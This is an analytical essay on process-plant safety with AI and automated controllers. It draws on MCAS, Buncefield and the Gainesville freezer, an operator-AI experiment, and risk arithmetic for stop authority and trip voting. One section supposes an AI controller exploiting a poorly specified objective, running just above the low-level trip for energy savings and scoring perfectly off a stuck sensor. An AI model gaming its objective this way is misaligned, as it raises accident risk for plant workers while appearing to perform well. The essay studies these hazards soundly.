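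The pilots also had poor information. The false angle-of-attack reading set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. A message that the two angle sensors disagreed would have been more helpful, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. In their final report, summarised in AVweb's *Lion Air*, the Indonesian investigators faulted the documentation given to pilots, as well as the crew's performance and the maintenance of the sensor.

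Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alerts the sensor would have caused. There was already evidence against the assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation, according to a Fortune (2020) report on a congressional investigation.

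### Which lessons apply to a plant?

Most of the changes the FAA required have a close equivalent on the oil and gas separator. The equivalents in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the FAA.

| Fault in the original MCAS | Required change | Equivalent on the separator |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate it | Use both sensors | Compare two level sensors before making a large valve movement |
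| It acted again after each correction by the pilots | One activation until the angle returns to normal | Do not repeat a valve movement that the operator has just reversed |
| Its commands could add up without a safe limit | Stop while the pilots still have enough control | Limit the valve's total movement as well as each step |
| The sensor-disagreement alert was optional in practice | Make the alert work on every aircraft | Sound an alarm when the level sensors disagree |
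| Safety depended on a fast response by the pilots | Make safety independent of how quickly they act | Provide a trip that does not wait for the operator |

An FAA official said the redesigned MCAS could not operate if the sensor readings differed by 5.5° or more (Shepardson, 2019). Under that rule, it would have stayed off on all three flights.

A plant cannot always use this solution. An airliner can fly without MCAS, so the software can switch off when its sensors disagree. The separator always needs something to control its outlet valve, so if its two level sensors disagree, the plant needs a third measurement or a safe way to stop. But a plant, unlike an aircraft in flight, can often stop. A working trip would protect against an accident caused by a bad controller even if the operator did nothing, whereas the MAX had no comparable backup to its pilots.

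The Ethiopian flight also shows that switching off a controller does not undo what it has already done. An operator who takes over the separator inherits the valve position and liquid level the controller left. If the vessel is nearly empty by then, the operator has to start with an emergency correction. A takeover procedure therefore needs to specify where to set the valve, as well as provide a button to disconnect the controller.

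### A freezer that kept filling

On January 28, 2021, a control loop at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, acted on a false reading, with fatal results. CSB's *Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023) describes a freezer that dipped chicken in a bath of liquid nitrogen. The freezer measured the nitrogen level with a bubbler tube, which releases a steady stream of gas beneath the surface. Deeper liquid pushes harder on the gas, so the pressure in the tube indicates the level.

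Something bent the tube upwards, probably while two maintenance workers were trying to fix a problem with the freezer that morning. With its tip out of the liquid, the tube read zero, and the controller called for more nitrogen. The tip was above the bath's overflow level, so no amount of nitrogen could have corrected the reading.

The freezer had a high-level interlock that should have closed the supply valves, but it took its reading from the same tube as the controller. This was a real accident involving a shared level sensor, as in the separator example. When the CSB later filled the freezer with water to test it, the controller measured no liquid with the bent tube and called for maximum flow while water poured over the side. Both the controller and the interlock worked properly with a straight tube.

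The nitrogen evaporated and displaced the air in a partly enclosed room, killing the two maintenance workers and four other employees who went to investigate or help. The freezer had emergency stop buttons, but nobody pressed one until a firefighter did at 10:36, about 20 minutes after a manager had closed the valves on the storage tanks outside. The CSB could not establish whether the two workers knew that the bath was overflowing or had time to stop it. It recommended that the supplier check that people can reach the stop buttons safely during a release.

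The Gainesville accident is good evidence that a controller can make a sensor fault worse, because the CSB reproduced the behaviour with the original equipment. The false level reading was below the controller's target, so the controller kept filling the bath. At Texas City the level reading was also far too low, but it stayed above the target, so automatic control would have kept draining the tower. To predict whether a controller will make a false reading more dangerous, an engineer has to know which side of the target the reading will fall on, as well as how wrong it is.

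### Buncefield: nothing stopped the filling

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had the independent high-level switch that the freezer lacked, but the switch did not work. On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, gives the sequence:

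| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Delivery begins |
| 03:05 | The level gauge sticks while the tank continues to fill |
| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Somebody presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

The pipeline was carrying at least 550 cubic metres an hour. If all of it went into Tank 912, the tank took in about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, between when the gauge stuck and when the spill began. The display showed no change during that time, and none of the gauge's three high-level alarms sounded, because they all depended on the same reading. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and the fire burned for five days, but nobody died.

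The independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves automatically. It had a lever for testing, and after each test a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. The contractors who installed the switch did not fit a padlock because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Without it, the periodic tests left the switch unable to work.

The weakness at the Buncefield depot was that staff relied on automatic equipment to tell them when to stop, and supervisors normally filled tanks until an alarm sounded. No controller there acted on the false reading by opening a valve, as the one in Gainesville did. The supervisors also had little power to intervene, because other sites controlled two of the three incoming pipelines, including the one filling Tank 912. To stop that pipeline in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring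 site. Their screen had a red "stop" button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

Staff knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week, and one supervisor had asked for a backup switch. Staff usually freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. The same poor maintenance allowed the faults in both the gauge and the switch to persist, although a calculation could have treated the two failures as independent because their physical causes differed. The regulators point out that each device's weakness increased the depot's reliance on the other.

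### Why do trips outrank operators?

These accidents do not justify giving the operator the last word over every automatic system. Wen comes close to recommending this, arguing that AI has no value judgement at present and should not have higher priority than people. But Wen's definition of AI includes automatic shutdown systems, so the rule, taken literally, would let an operator cancel a trip and risk another accident like the one at Formosa. Engineers already accept that a trip overrules the operator, and they have good reasons to give it more authority than a controller.

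A basic trip applies a single fixed limit, so an engineer can predict what it will do for any input. It does not have to estimate the state of the whole plant or choose the best action.

A trip may sit idle for years, so a fault can remain hidden until the plant needs it. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year and staff test the trip every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, provided staff find and repair every fault at each test. For example, if a trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and staff test it every year, this probability is about 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01.

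The formula fails if nobody repairs the equipment or if the test disables it. Another tank at Buncefield operated without an independent switch for at least nine months. Over a year that included those months, its automatic shutdown would have had an average failure probability of at least 0.75. An analyst who assumed 0.01 would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 75.

The trip needs its own sensor, logic and valve, separate from the controller's. The freezer in Gainesville did not have them. A second bubbler tube would have helped, but one accident could have bent both. The CSB considered the possibility that a mass of frozen chicken had become wedged against the tube, and such a mass could also have hit a second tube beside it. A level sensor that works on a different principle would have given better protection.

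An ordinary trip can only move its valve towards the safe position. A faulty sensor can prevent a needed trip or cause a false one, but it cannot make the trip keep adding nitrogen to an overflowing bath. A controller must be able to move its valve both ways, so a false reading can make it drive the process towards danger. The trip's advantage is smaller in a reactor that needs continuous cooling.

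In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, accepts AI in the control layer if a person can override it and its authority has limits. He would not let AI change trip settings or bypass a safeguard, and he wants the protective layers to remain predictable and separate. He offers no accident data, but the freezer and Buncefield support his central principle that the control function should not be its own last line of defence. Separation also matters for security, because an attacker who can reach both the controller and the shutdown system can defeat both.

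### Unfamiliar readings

An AI controller can suffer from all of the faults above, and learning from data adds others. A learned model is most reliable on inputs similar to its training data, and a broken sensor can produce inputs that are very different. Suppose engineers train an AI on data from a separator whose level averages 0.50 m, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the level sensor fails and reads zero, the input is 50 standard deviations below the mean.

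An ordinary controller would also respond badly to this reading. If it moves the valve by 2 percentage points for each centimetre of error, a 50 cm error calls for a movement of 100 points, and the valve goes to the end of its range. But an engineer can calculate this by hand before the plant starts. A neural network's response depends on how it extrapolates beyond its training data. It might close the valve, open it or leave it alone, and the engineer has to run the model to find out.

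A simple rule can reject a reading of zero before it reaches the model, but would not catch a stuck sensor or a small bias. A model trained on a simulator in which every sensor works has no examples of such faults to learn from.

A learned model could have an advantage here because it can use many sensors at once. The AI on the butadiene extraction unit at Kawasaki reads 363 sensors. If a level reading stays fixed while liquid flows into a closed vessel, the flow readings contradict it, and a model trained on examples of this fault could detect the contradiction. In Gainesville, a flow meter recorded nitrogen going into a freezer that the controller measured as empty. However, the meter reported only every 30 minutes, and some of the nitrogen went to another part of the freezer.

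Plants do not necessarily need AI for this check. Later versions of Buncefield's gauge system could sound an alarm when the tank level did not match the filling data. The regulators concluded that such an alarm might have warned the supervisors in time. A fixed check is also easier to test than a model that uses data from hundreds of sensors.

### False confidence

Making an AI refer uncertain cases to the operator is a weak safeguard, because a bad sensor reading can corrupt both the AI's estimate of the plant's state and its confidence in that estimate.

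The Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a sensor reading, shows how this happens. It is not a learned model, but many control systems use it, and its arithmetic is easy to follow. If the prediction has uncertainty σₚ and the reading has uncertainty σᵣ, then:

estimate = (prediction/σₚ² + reading/σᵣ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σᵣ²)

uncertainty of the estimate = 1 / √(1/σₚ² + 1/σᵣ²)

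Suppose the filter predicts a level of 0.50 m with an uncertainty of 2 cm, and the sensor reads 0.60 m with an assumed uncertainty of 1 cm. The combined estimate is 0.58 m, with an uncertainty of 0.9 cm. If the real level is 0.50 m, the false reading has put the estimate off by 8 cm while cutting the calculated uncertainty by more than half. The formula for the uncertainty doesn't include the reading, so the result would be the same whatever the sensor showed.

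Engineers can add a test for surprising readings. It would easily catch the 10 cm gap in this example, which is about 4.5 times the normal scatter between prediction and reading. But it can miss a slow drift. If the reading rises by 1 mm a minute while the real level stays the same, the filter starts each new prediction from a previous estimate that has already risen with the readings. With the uncertainties above, the gap between prediction and reading never exceeds about 1.3 mm, far below the normal scatter of 2.2 cm. After 100 minutes, the estimate is 10 cm too high and its reported uncertainty is still 0.9 cm.

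A learned model may calculate its confidence differently, but it has the same problem if the calculation relies on the faulty sensor. An AI that has to refer uncertain cases to the operator would then keep control of the valve just when it should hand over. A separate level sensor that the model does not use can reveal the error if the plant compares the two sensors' readings outside the model.

### Hazards missing from the objective

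Even with perfect sensors, an AI controller optimizes only for what its designers included in its objective. Suppose they reward an AI on the separator for saving energy and keeping the flow steady, but don't penalize it for operating close to the low-level trip. The AI might learn to hold the level just above the trip limit. Nothing would look wrong in normal operation, but a small disturbance that the vessel could have absorbed at a higher level would now cause a trip.

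If such disturbances used to cause a trip once every ten years and now cause one every year, and nothing else changes, the expected frequency of accidents rises tenfold. The energy savings would show up in the company's accounts immediately, while the extra risk might go unnoticed for years.

A sensor fault can prevent a penalty from being applied even when the designers included one. If the AI's reward depends on the measured level, a sensor stuck at 0.50 m produces a perfect score while the vessel empties. An AI that keeps learning while it runs could learn from this that its valve movements have no effect on the level. Training the model in advance and then freezing its parameters avoids this problem, but the model would still act on the false reading.

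Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that engineers may overlook such problems because traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents result from broken parts and the system's behaviour is fixed. An AI can operate exactly as its designers trained it and still create a hazard. The researchers recommend STPA, a method in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a model of what controls what, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. For the separator, one such action would be opening the outlet valve when the level is already low.

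This method can identify dangerous actions even when no component fails, which suits an AI with a badly chosen objective. It still depends on analysts thinking of the right hazards. The paper demonstrates the method on an AI that monitors chats for an intelligence agency, so the demonstration is not evidence of how well the method would work on a chemical plant.

### Inspecting and testing a learned controller

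A large model has too many possible inputs for engineers to test them all. Even if each of Kawasaki's 363 sensors could show only "high" or "low", there would be about 10¹⁰⁹ combinations. Engineers can narrow these down for an ordinary control program by reading its rules, but for a neural network they have to rely much more on testing samples of them.

Some engineers may use AI to help with the safety analysis itself. Frank (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and process safety*, put process-safety questions to AI tools and found errors and omissions in the answers. He concluded that the tools were not ready to replace the knowledge companies lose when senior staff retire, and he advised caution, especially for less experienced people. He examined AI as a source of advice, not as a controller, and newer models may do better. His caution still matters for AI controllers, because an engineer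 who accepts an incomplete list of hazards may leave the missing ones out of the AI's objective, limits and tests.

None of the accidents above involved a learned controller, so they cannot show how often one would mishandle a faulty sensor. Normal operation is not a good test either, because four years of running at Yokkaichi could include very few serious sensor faults, or none. Engineers can get better evidence by running the AI in a simulator with sensors that stick, drift or read too high by different amounts, and recording both the real level and the level the AI receives. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one fault in a hundred leads to an overflow, they would need about 300 of these runs without an overflow. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault they included, and only as far as the simulator behaves like the plant.

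They should also test an ordinary controller on the same faults. Even an AI that overflows the vessel in 5% of runs would be an improvement if the controller it replaced did so in 20%. That comparison could justify using the AI to move the outlet valve, but not letting it overrule the trip, which has to work in the 5% of runs where the AI fails.

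## Does pairing an operator with an AI make a plant safer?

A plant that installs an AI normally keeps its operators, so its safety depends on how well the operators and the AI work together. The pair could do better than either alone if each catches the other's mistakes, or worse than the AI alone if the operator rejects its good advice and accepts its bad advice. A European research project that included the Politecnico di Torino studied how people perform with an AI adviser in a simulated control room.

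### The formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant made formaldehyde from methanol and air and had 80 alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe the whole experiment, which had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They trained for an hour and then spent an hour on three scenarios, in four groups:

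| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsorted | On paper | No |
| 2 | Sorted by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Sorted by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Sorted by priority | On screen | Yes |

In the first scenario, the pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand to keep the pressure up. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails, so the operator switches to a slow backup and turns down a pump to gain time. If the pressure falls too far, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture. In the third, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both fail. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair.

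The AI has two parts. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model that the researchers built from expert knowledge and physical equations. It can detect a problem before the alarm sounds, and it selects the relevant procedure step. If that step calls for a valve or pump setting, the second part, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, calculates an exact value. The screen shows this value only if it is within the influence diagram's range, and otherwise shows just the range. This check can catch an odd recommendation from the agent, but it protects less against a faulty sensor because both parts use the same process measurements.

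The participant acknowledges the advice by clicking a button and then carries it out, so the person has the last word on every action.

### Faster work, similar outcomes

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, preprint) compared groups 3 and 4, which differed only in the AI advice. The later journal version is titled *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. The researchers recorded every action and alarm, gave participants smartwatches and eye-tracking glasses, and asked them about their workload and situational awareness (their understanding of what is happening in the plant and what will happen next).

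| Measure | Group with AI, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Time to first action, last action and recovery | Shorter |
| Match between actions and the procedure manual | Closer |
| Alarms, and process screens opened | Fewer |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness scores | Lower |
| Final state of the plant | Nearly the same |
| Overall performance | Lower in the preprint, higher in the journal version |

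The plant's final state is the most direct measure of safety here. It shows whether the participant kept the plant safe, let air into the tank, caused a shutdown or let the reactor overheat. The AI group worked faster but had nearly the same outcomes.

The experiment was too small to prove that the AI made no difference to safety. Both versions give a total of 47 participants, although their group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in serious failures from 20% to 10%. The statistically significant results that the researchers report are correlations between measures, such as heavier workload and slower recovery, not differences between the groups.

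The reversal in overall performance is harder to interpret. In the preprint, the group without AI did better overall according to the results section, but the AI group did better according to the discussion. In the journal version, the results also favour the AI group. Both versions define overall performance by ranking participants on recovery time, and the AI group recovered faster, so the journal's result fits that definition better. But both also describe the measure as how correctly a participant stabilised the system, which is different from how quickly. The project's dataset (described in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas, 2024) is public, so other researchers could check the result.

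The findings on situational awareness are also uncertain. The abstracts of both versions report that the AI increased it, but the results sections report that it was lower. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), from the same project, suggests that awareness may fall because operators come to depend on the guidance.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. They asked participants questions during each scenario, and the list includes separate questions for the AI group, such as what the AI's suggestion was about. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many others. For a second questionnaire, both versions give the score as demand (how complex and unstable the situation feels) minus supply (the attention a person has available), so a lower score would be better. The usual formula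 is understanding plus supply minus demand, so this may be a misprint.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) later analysed heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size in 41 participants with and without AI support. These signals can help measure strain, but they cannot show whether a person has understood the plant correctly.

### Cheaper improvements

Some of the clearest lessons from the wider experiment were about alarms rather than AI. Group 1, with unsorted alarms, reacted more slowly than the others, opened more screens than necessary and chose alarms by trial and error. Amazu and colleagues report that sorting the alarms by priority made a big difference. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) also treats alarm systems and procedures as essential support for operators in critical situations. A company that installed an AI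 and sorted its alarms at the same time could easily credit the AI with an improvement that came from the sorting.

One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In a real plant this would have been a false trip. Making the buttons different colours would probably have prevented the mistake, but an AI adviser would not have.

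### Too many alarms to follow the advice

The AI helped least in the third scenario, when alarms flooded in. The AI group followed the procedure less closely than before, reported a higher workload, and found it hard to follow the recommended settings precisely. The AI kept changing its recommendation as the reactor changed, so participants had to read and enter new values while dealing with the alarms.

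Advice from a person did not solve this problem either. The supervisor in the third scenario told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them concentrated on it exclusively. The same advice from an AI would have had to compete with the same alarms for their attention.

The researchers suggest that when events move too fast for a person to follow the AI's advice, either the AI could take full control or the operator could handle the situation manually. Their experiment cannot show which is better because no group let the AI act on its own.

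They also trained a statistical model to predict from the plant's logs which participants would fail the third scenario, and reported 95.8% accuracy. But they identified the model's warning state by checking which state appeared in the participants who failed, so the result needs to be confirmed with new participants before a plant could use the model to decide when an operator needs help.

### What if the advice is wrong?

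The experiment cannot show how well operators catch an AI's mistakes, because the researchers assumed that its advice was always optimal. They measured a participant's error as the gap between the participant's setting and the one the AI recommended, so anyone who correctly rejected a bad recommendation would have scored badly.

The participants rejected good advice. Many in the AI group used the on-screen procedures instead, and some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Some did not notice its suggestions at first or skipped important steps.

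Among the six participants the researchers examined individually, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the on-screen procedures, while the least experienced relied on the AI. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but if this holds more widely, the operators best able to spot the AI's bad advice may also ignore its good advice, and beginners may accept both.

A simple model shows why wrong advice matters so much. Let p be the chance that the AI's advice is right. The operator accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability w. After rejecting the advice, the operator chooses the right action with probability h. Then:

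chance of the right action = p × [a + (1 − a) × h] + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × h

The first term covers cases where the AI is right and the second covers cases where it is wrong. For illustration, suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and an unaided operator 80% of the time:

| Who decides | Chance of the right action |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80% |
| AI alone | 95% |
| Operator who accepts 90% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice | 93.5% |
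| Operator who accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice | 96.7% |
| The same operator, but right only 20% of the time when the AI is wrong | 94.0% |

All three pairs do much better than the operator alone, but only one beats the AI alone. In that pair, the operator can usually tell good advice from bad and has an independent basis for a better decision. In the last row, a false reading misleads both the operator and the AI. The operator still rejects most of the wrong advice but rarely finds the right action, so the pair loses more when the operator occasionally rejects good advice than it gains from the operator's checking.

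In the Torino experiment, p was assumed to be 1, so the second term was zero. In this model, advice that is always right can only help, although in practice it may also distract people. The experiment therefore tested whether good advice helps a student, not whether an operator makes an AI safer.

A better test would give the AI a false pressure reading in some runs, while the operator has a second, accurate gauge. In other runs, the operator's gauge would be wrong and the AI's reading right. The researchers would count how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, and would include runs in which the AI acts alone. They should also use experienced operators, since the journal version describes its students as non-experts.

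Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until operators ask for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. This could reduce automation bias, but it would lose the early warning, one of the AI's main advantages. A compromise would be to show the warning at once and hold back the recommended action.

### A risk model of a separator

Risk models can cover accidents too rare to appear in an experiment, but their results depend on their inputs and assumptions. In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen modelled a separator in which a controller limits the pressure by adjusting the inlet valve. If the controller fails, the vessel could burst. The "AI" in this model is ordinary automation, not a learned controller.

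A layer of protection analysis of the separator multiplies four failure probabilities: 0.01 for the controller, 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm, 0.01 for the safety instrumented system and 0.01 for a manual shutdown. The result is 10⁻⁷, or one accident in ten million deviations from normal operation.

Two of these four safeguards depend on people, and often on the same person. An operator who misunderstands the alarm is less likely than usual to press the shutdown button. If such an operator fails to press it half the time, the accident probability becomes 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times as high.

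Wen therefore also used a Bayesian network, a model in which one event can change the probability of another. The network includes causes of equipment failure, such as faulty sensors and power cuts, and 15 influences on human error, such as fatigue, noise and time pressure. The accident probability is 7.62 × 10⁻⁶ with the most favourable inputs and 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ with the least favourable, about 76 and 1,100 times the result from simple multiplication.

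Wen reports how often each stage of protection ends the event, so it is possible to work out how often each one fails when the event reaches it:

| Stage | Simple multiplication | Network, best case | Network, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Operator does not correct the problem | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Safety instrumented system fails | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
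| Manual shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| All four fail | 10⁻⁷ | 7.62 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ |

The largest change is in the safety instrumented system, which fails between a quarter and half of the times it is needed. This could be due to common causes, such as a power cut that disables both the controller and the trip. But the network also uses more pessimistic data, with a failure probability of 0.105 to 0.215 for a sensor, whereas the simple calculation uses only 0.01 for the entire control loop. Wen changed both the data and the links between failures, so the factors of 76 and 1,100 do not measure how much the links alone increase the risk.

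The network's results also appear to contain an error. The chance that the controller, the operator and the safety instrumented system all fail drops from 0.0029 in the best case to 0.0013 in the worst. It should not drop, because every component and human failure is at least as likely in the worst case as in the best.

Many of the links rest on expert judgement. In the one example that Wen prints, noise alone has a 2.1% chance of causing a failure and heat alone has a 10% chance, but the two together make failure certain. This is surprising, because the combined chance would be about 12% if their effects were independent.

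### An inverted probability

Wen compares these results with a failure probability of 8.15 × 10⁻⁴ in one year for the same separator without an operator. That figure is unsound, but Wen concludes from the comparison that people are an important way to compensate for AI failure, because all the results with an operator are lower.

As with the faultless runs at Yokkaichi, e^(−λt) is the chance that nothing fails in time t, so the chance that an unrepaired component has failed is 1 − e^(−λt). The pressure transmitter has a rate of 500 failures per million hours, and a year has 8,760 hours, so λt is 4.38 and e^(−4.38) is 0.0125. Wen's table lists 0.0125 as the probability of failure, but it is the probability of surviving the year. The other components have the same problem:

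| Component | Failures per million hours | "Failure probability" in Wen's table | Correct chance of failing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 500 | 0.0125 | 0.987 |
| Pressure controller | 800 | 0.000905 | 0.9991 |
| Pressure control valve | 1,500 | 0.00000197 | 0.999998 |
| Sensors for the shutdown system | 346 | 0.0483 | 0.952 |
| Logic for the shutdown system | 500 | 0.0125 | 0.987 |
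| Shutdown valve | 1,340 | 0.00000798 | 0.99999 |

The mistake is visible even without the formula, because the component that fails most often, the control valve, has the lowest "failure probability".

Adding the table's values for the first three components gives 0.0134, and adding the last three gives 0.0608. Multiplying the two sums gives 8.15 × 10⁻⁴, the figure for the plant without an operator. With the correct probabilities, both the control system and the shutdown system would almost certainly fail during the year, so the result would be about 1.

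That is not a realistic accident probability either, because plants repair broken equipment and an accident requires both systems to be broken at the same time. The failure rates also look too high. The three control components together would fail about every 15 days, or 280 times as often as the lowest rate that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system.

Replacing 8.15 × 10⁻⁴ with 1 would make the operator look far more valuable but would be just as misleading. The comparison also mixes units, because the figure without an operator covers a year while the simple calculation with an operator covers a single deviation.

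A fairer comparison uses the same method and data for both cases. Leaving the two human safeguards out of the simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, so the operator appears to make the plant a thousand times safer. That factor comes from the 0.1 and 0.01 that Wen assigned to the operator's actions. The calculation therefore assumes, rather than tests, that operators compensate for equipment failures.

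The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an operator makes things worse. It multiplies the risk by a number below 1 for each human safeguard, so adding a person always lowers the calculated risk. But at Three Mile Island, Formosa and Bayer, people defeated protective equipment. If an operator wrongly bypassed the safety instrumented system in one in twenty of the cases where the plant needed it, the system's failure probability would rise from 0.01 to about 0.06, and the accident probability would rise sixfold.

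### Sixty accident reports

Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, used real accidents instead of assumed probabilities. They compared 30 CSB reports on process plants with 30 NTSB reports on vehicles with different levels of automation. None of the plants used AI, so the researchers treat those accidents as a guide to problems that AI might bring. They assigned each accident to one main type of failure:

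| Type of failure | Process plants | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in a procedure or operation | 8 | 6 |
| Over-reliance on automation | 6 | 9 |
| Passive monitoring | 5 | 11 |
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 4 | 3 |
| Missed or delayed maintenance | 7 | 1 |

Over-reliance and passive monitoring account for 11 of the plant accidents and 20 of the vehicle accidents. People mostly supervised the automation in the vehicles, but more often operated or maintained the equipment in the plants. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people do badly at monitoring a system that rarely needs them, and suggests these failures could become more common in plants as AI takes over routine control. But the comparison is loose, because a driver may have only seconds to react and less training than a plant operator.

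Human intervention fully succeeded in two of the 30 plant accidents and partly succeeded in three. In the 30 vehicle accidents, it fully succeeded in four and partly succeeded in six. Successful interventions rarely lead to an official investigation, so these figures do not show that operators usually fail. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates come from accident reports.

The same bias affects the comparison with automation. A safety instrumented system that shuts a plant down correctly also leaves no accident report, so the sample cannot show whether people or automatic systems are more reliable.

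The categories are uncertain too. A language-model tool extracted the information from the reports, and the first author checked and processed it. The two co-authors reviewed the results, but nobody classified the accidents without seeing the first author's choices. Most serious accidents also have several causes. Texas City, for example, involved over-reliance on a false reading, poor maintenance and a tired, overloaded operator. A table that allows one type per accident would leave out most of this.

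The paper's one full example shows that an "ineffective" intervention may reveal little about who should have the last word. In 2019 a worker at a chemical plant mixed two incompatible materials, which released hydrogen. Employees saw foam and fog and tried to ventilate and evacuate the building, but the gas exploded and killed four people. The researchers count this as a failed human intervention, but the plant had no working gas detector, so no automatic system disagreed with the employees or could have acted in their place.

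## Who should be able to stop the plant, and who should be able to prevent a stop?

A plant needs a rule, set in advance, for whose decision takes effect when an operator and an AI disagree about stopping it. There are four simple rules: the operator decides, the AI decides, either can stop the plant, or both must agree to stop it. Accident reports omit most successful and unnecessary stops, but arithmetic can at least show what a plant gains and loses under each rule.

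Suppose, for illustration, that the operator misses 10% of real hazards and the AI misses 1%, and that their misses are independent. Suppose also that when something looks odd but there is no real hazard, the operator stops the plant 1% of the time and the AI 2%.

| Rule | Who can stop the plant | Who can prevent a stop | Real hazards missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator decides | Operator | Operator | 10% | 1% |
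| AI decides | AI | AI | 1% | 2% |
| Either may stop | Each alone | Neither | 0.1% | 3% |
| Both must agree | Only the two together | Each alone | 10.9% | 0.02% |

Under "either", a hazard fails to trigger a stop only if the operator and the AI both miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. Under "both", the plant stops only if they both detect the hazard, which happens in 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, of cases. However, "either" causes more false stops, because a mistake by one party is enough to stop the plant, whereas "both" requires them to make the same mistake at the same time.

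Requiring the operator and the AI to agree before the plant stops is the least safe of the four rules. It misses more hazards than the operator alone, because either of them can block a stop by missing the hazard. The AI is much better at detecting hazards, but it can't act on one that the operator has missed. Requiring agreement would be cautious for a dangerous action, such as opening the bottom valve of a reactor.

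The 0.1% figure assumes that the operator and the AI miss hazards independently. Suppose instead that a single sensor fault hides 0.1% of hazards from both, and that their miss rates of 10% and 1% already include these. If either can stop the plant, the share of hazards missed rises to about 0.19%, and more than half of those misses come from the shared fault. A second sensor could bring the figure below 0.1%, which a better AI alone could not do.

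Operators may also become less watchful when they work with an AI. If they relied on it so much that they missed half of the hazards it missed, "either" would miss 0.5%, five times the original figure.

Even a 10% miss rate may be too optimistic, because people who recognise a hazard do not always stop. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study on pilots whose landing approach is unstable. The rules require them to abandon the landing, but they do so only about 3% of the time. If an operator were equally reluctant to stop a plant, the "both" rule would miss 97% of hazards and the "either" rule would miss 0.97%, hardly better than the AI alone.

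### How shutdown systems vote

Designers of safety instrumented systems make the same choice when they decide how many sensors must signal a trip before the plant shuts down. In a "one out of two" (1oo2) arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the plant. Under 2oo2 both must signal a trip, and under 2oo3 any two of three are enough. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide by the consultancy Kenexis, compares these arrangements using one set of sensor data.

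Kenexis's figures match a calculation in which all sensor failures are independent. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas that include common-cause failures through a factor β, the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. For two sensors under 1oo2, with hidden failures at a rate λ and a test every T years, the formula is:

probability of failure on demand = [(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2

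The first term covers independent failures and the second covers shared ones. The last two columns below apply Ye's formulas to Kenexis's data with β set at 10% for illustration. False trips are relative to those of a single sensor.

| Arrangement | Fails on demand (Kenexis) | False trips (Kenexis) | Fails on demand, β = 10% | False trips, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 1 | 3.3% | 1 |
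| 1oo2 ("either") | 0.14% | 2 | 0.45% | 2 |
| 2oo2 ("both") | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 | 6.6% | about 1/10 |
| 2oo3 | 0.43% | about 1/520 | 0.68% | about 1/10 |

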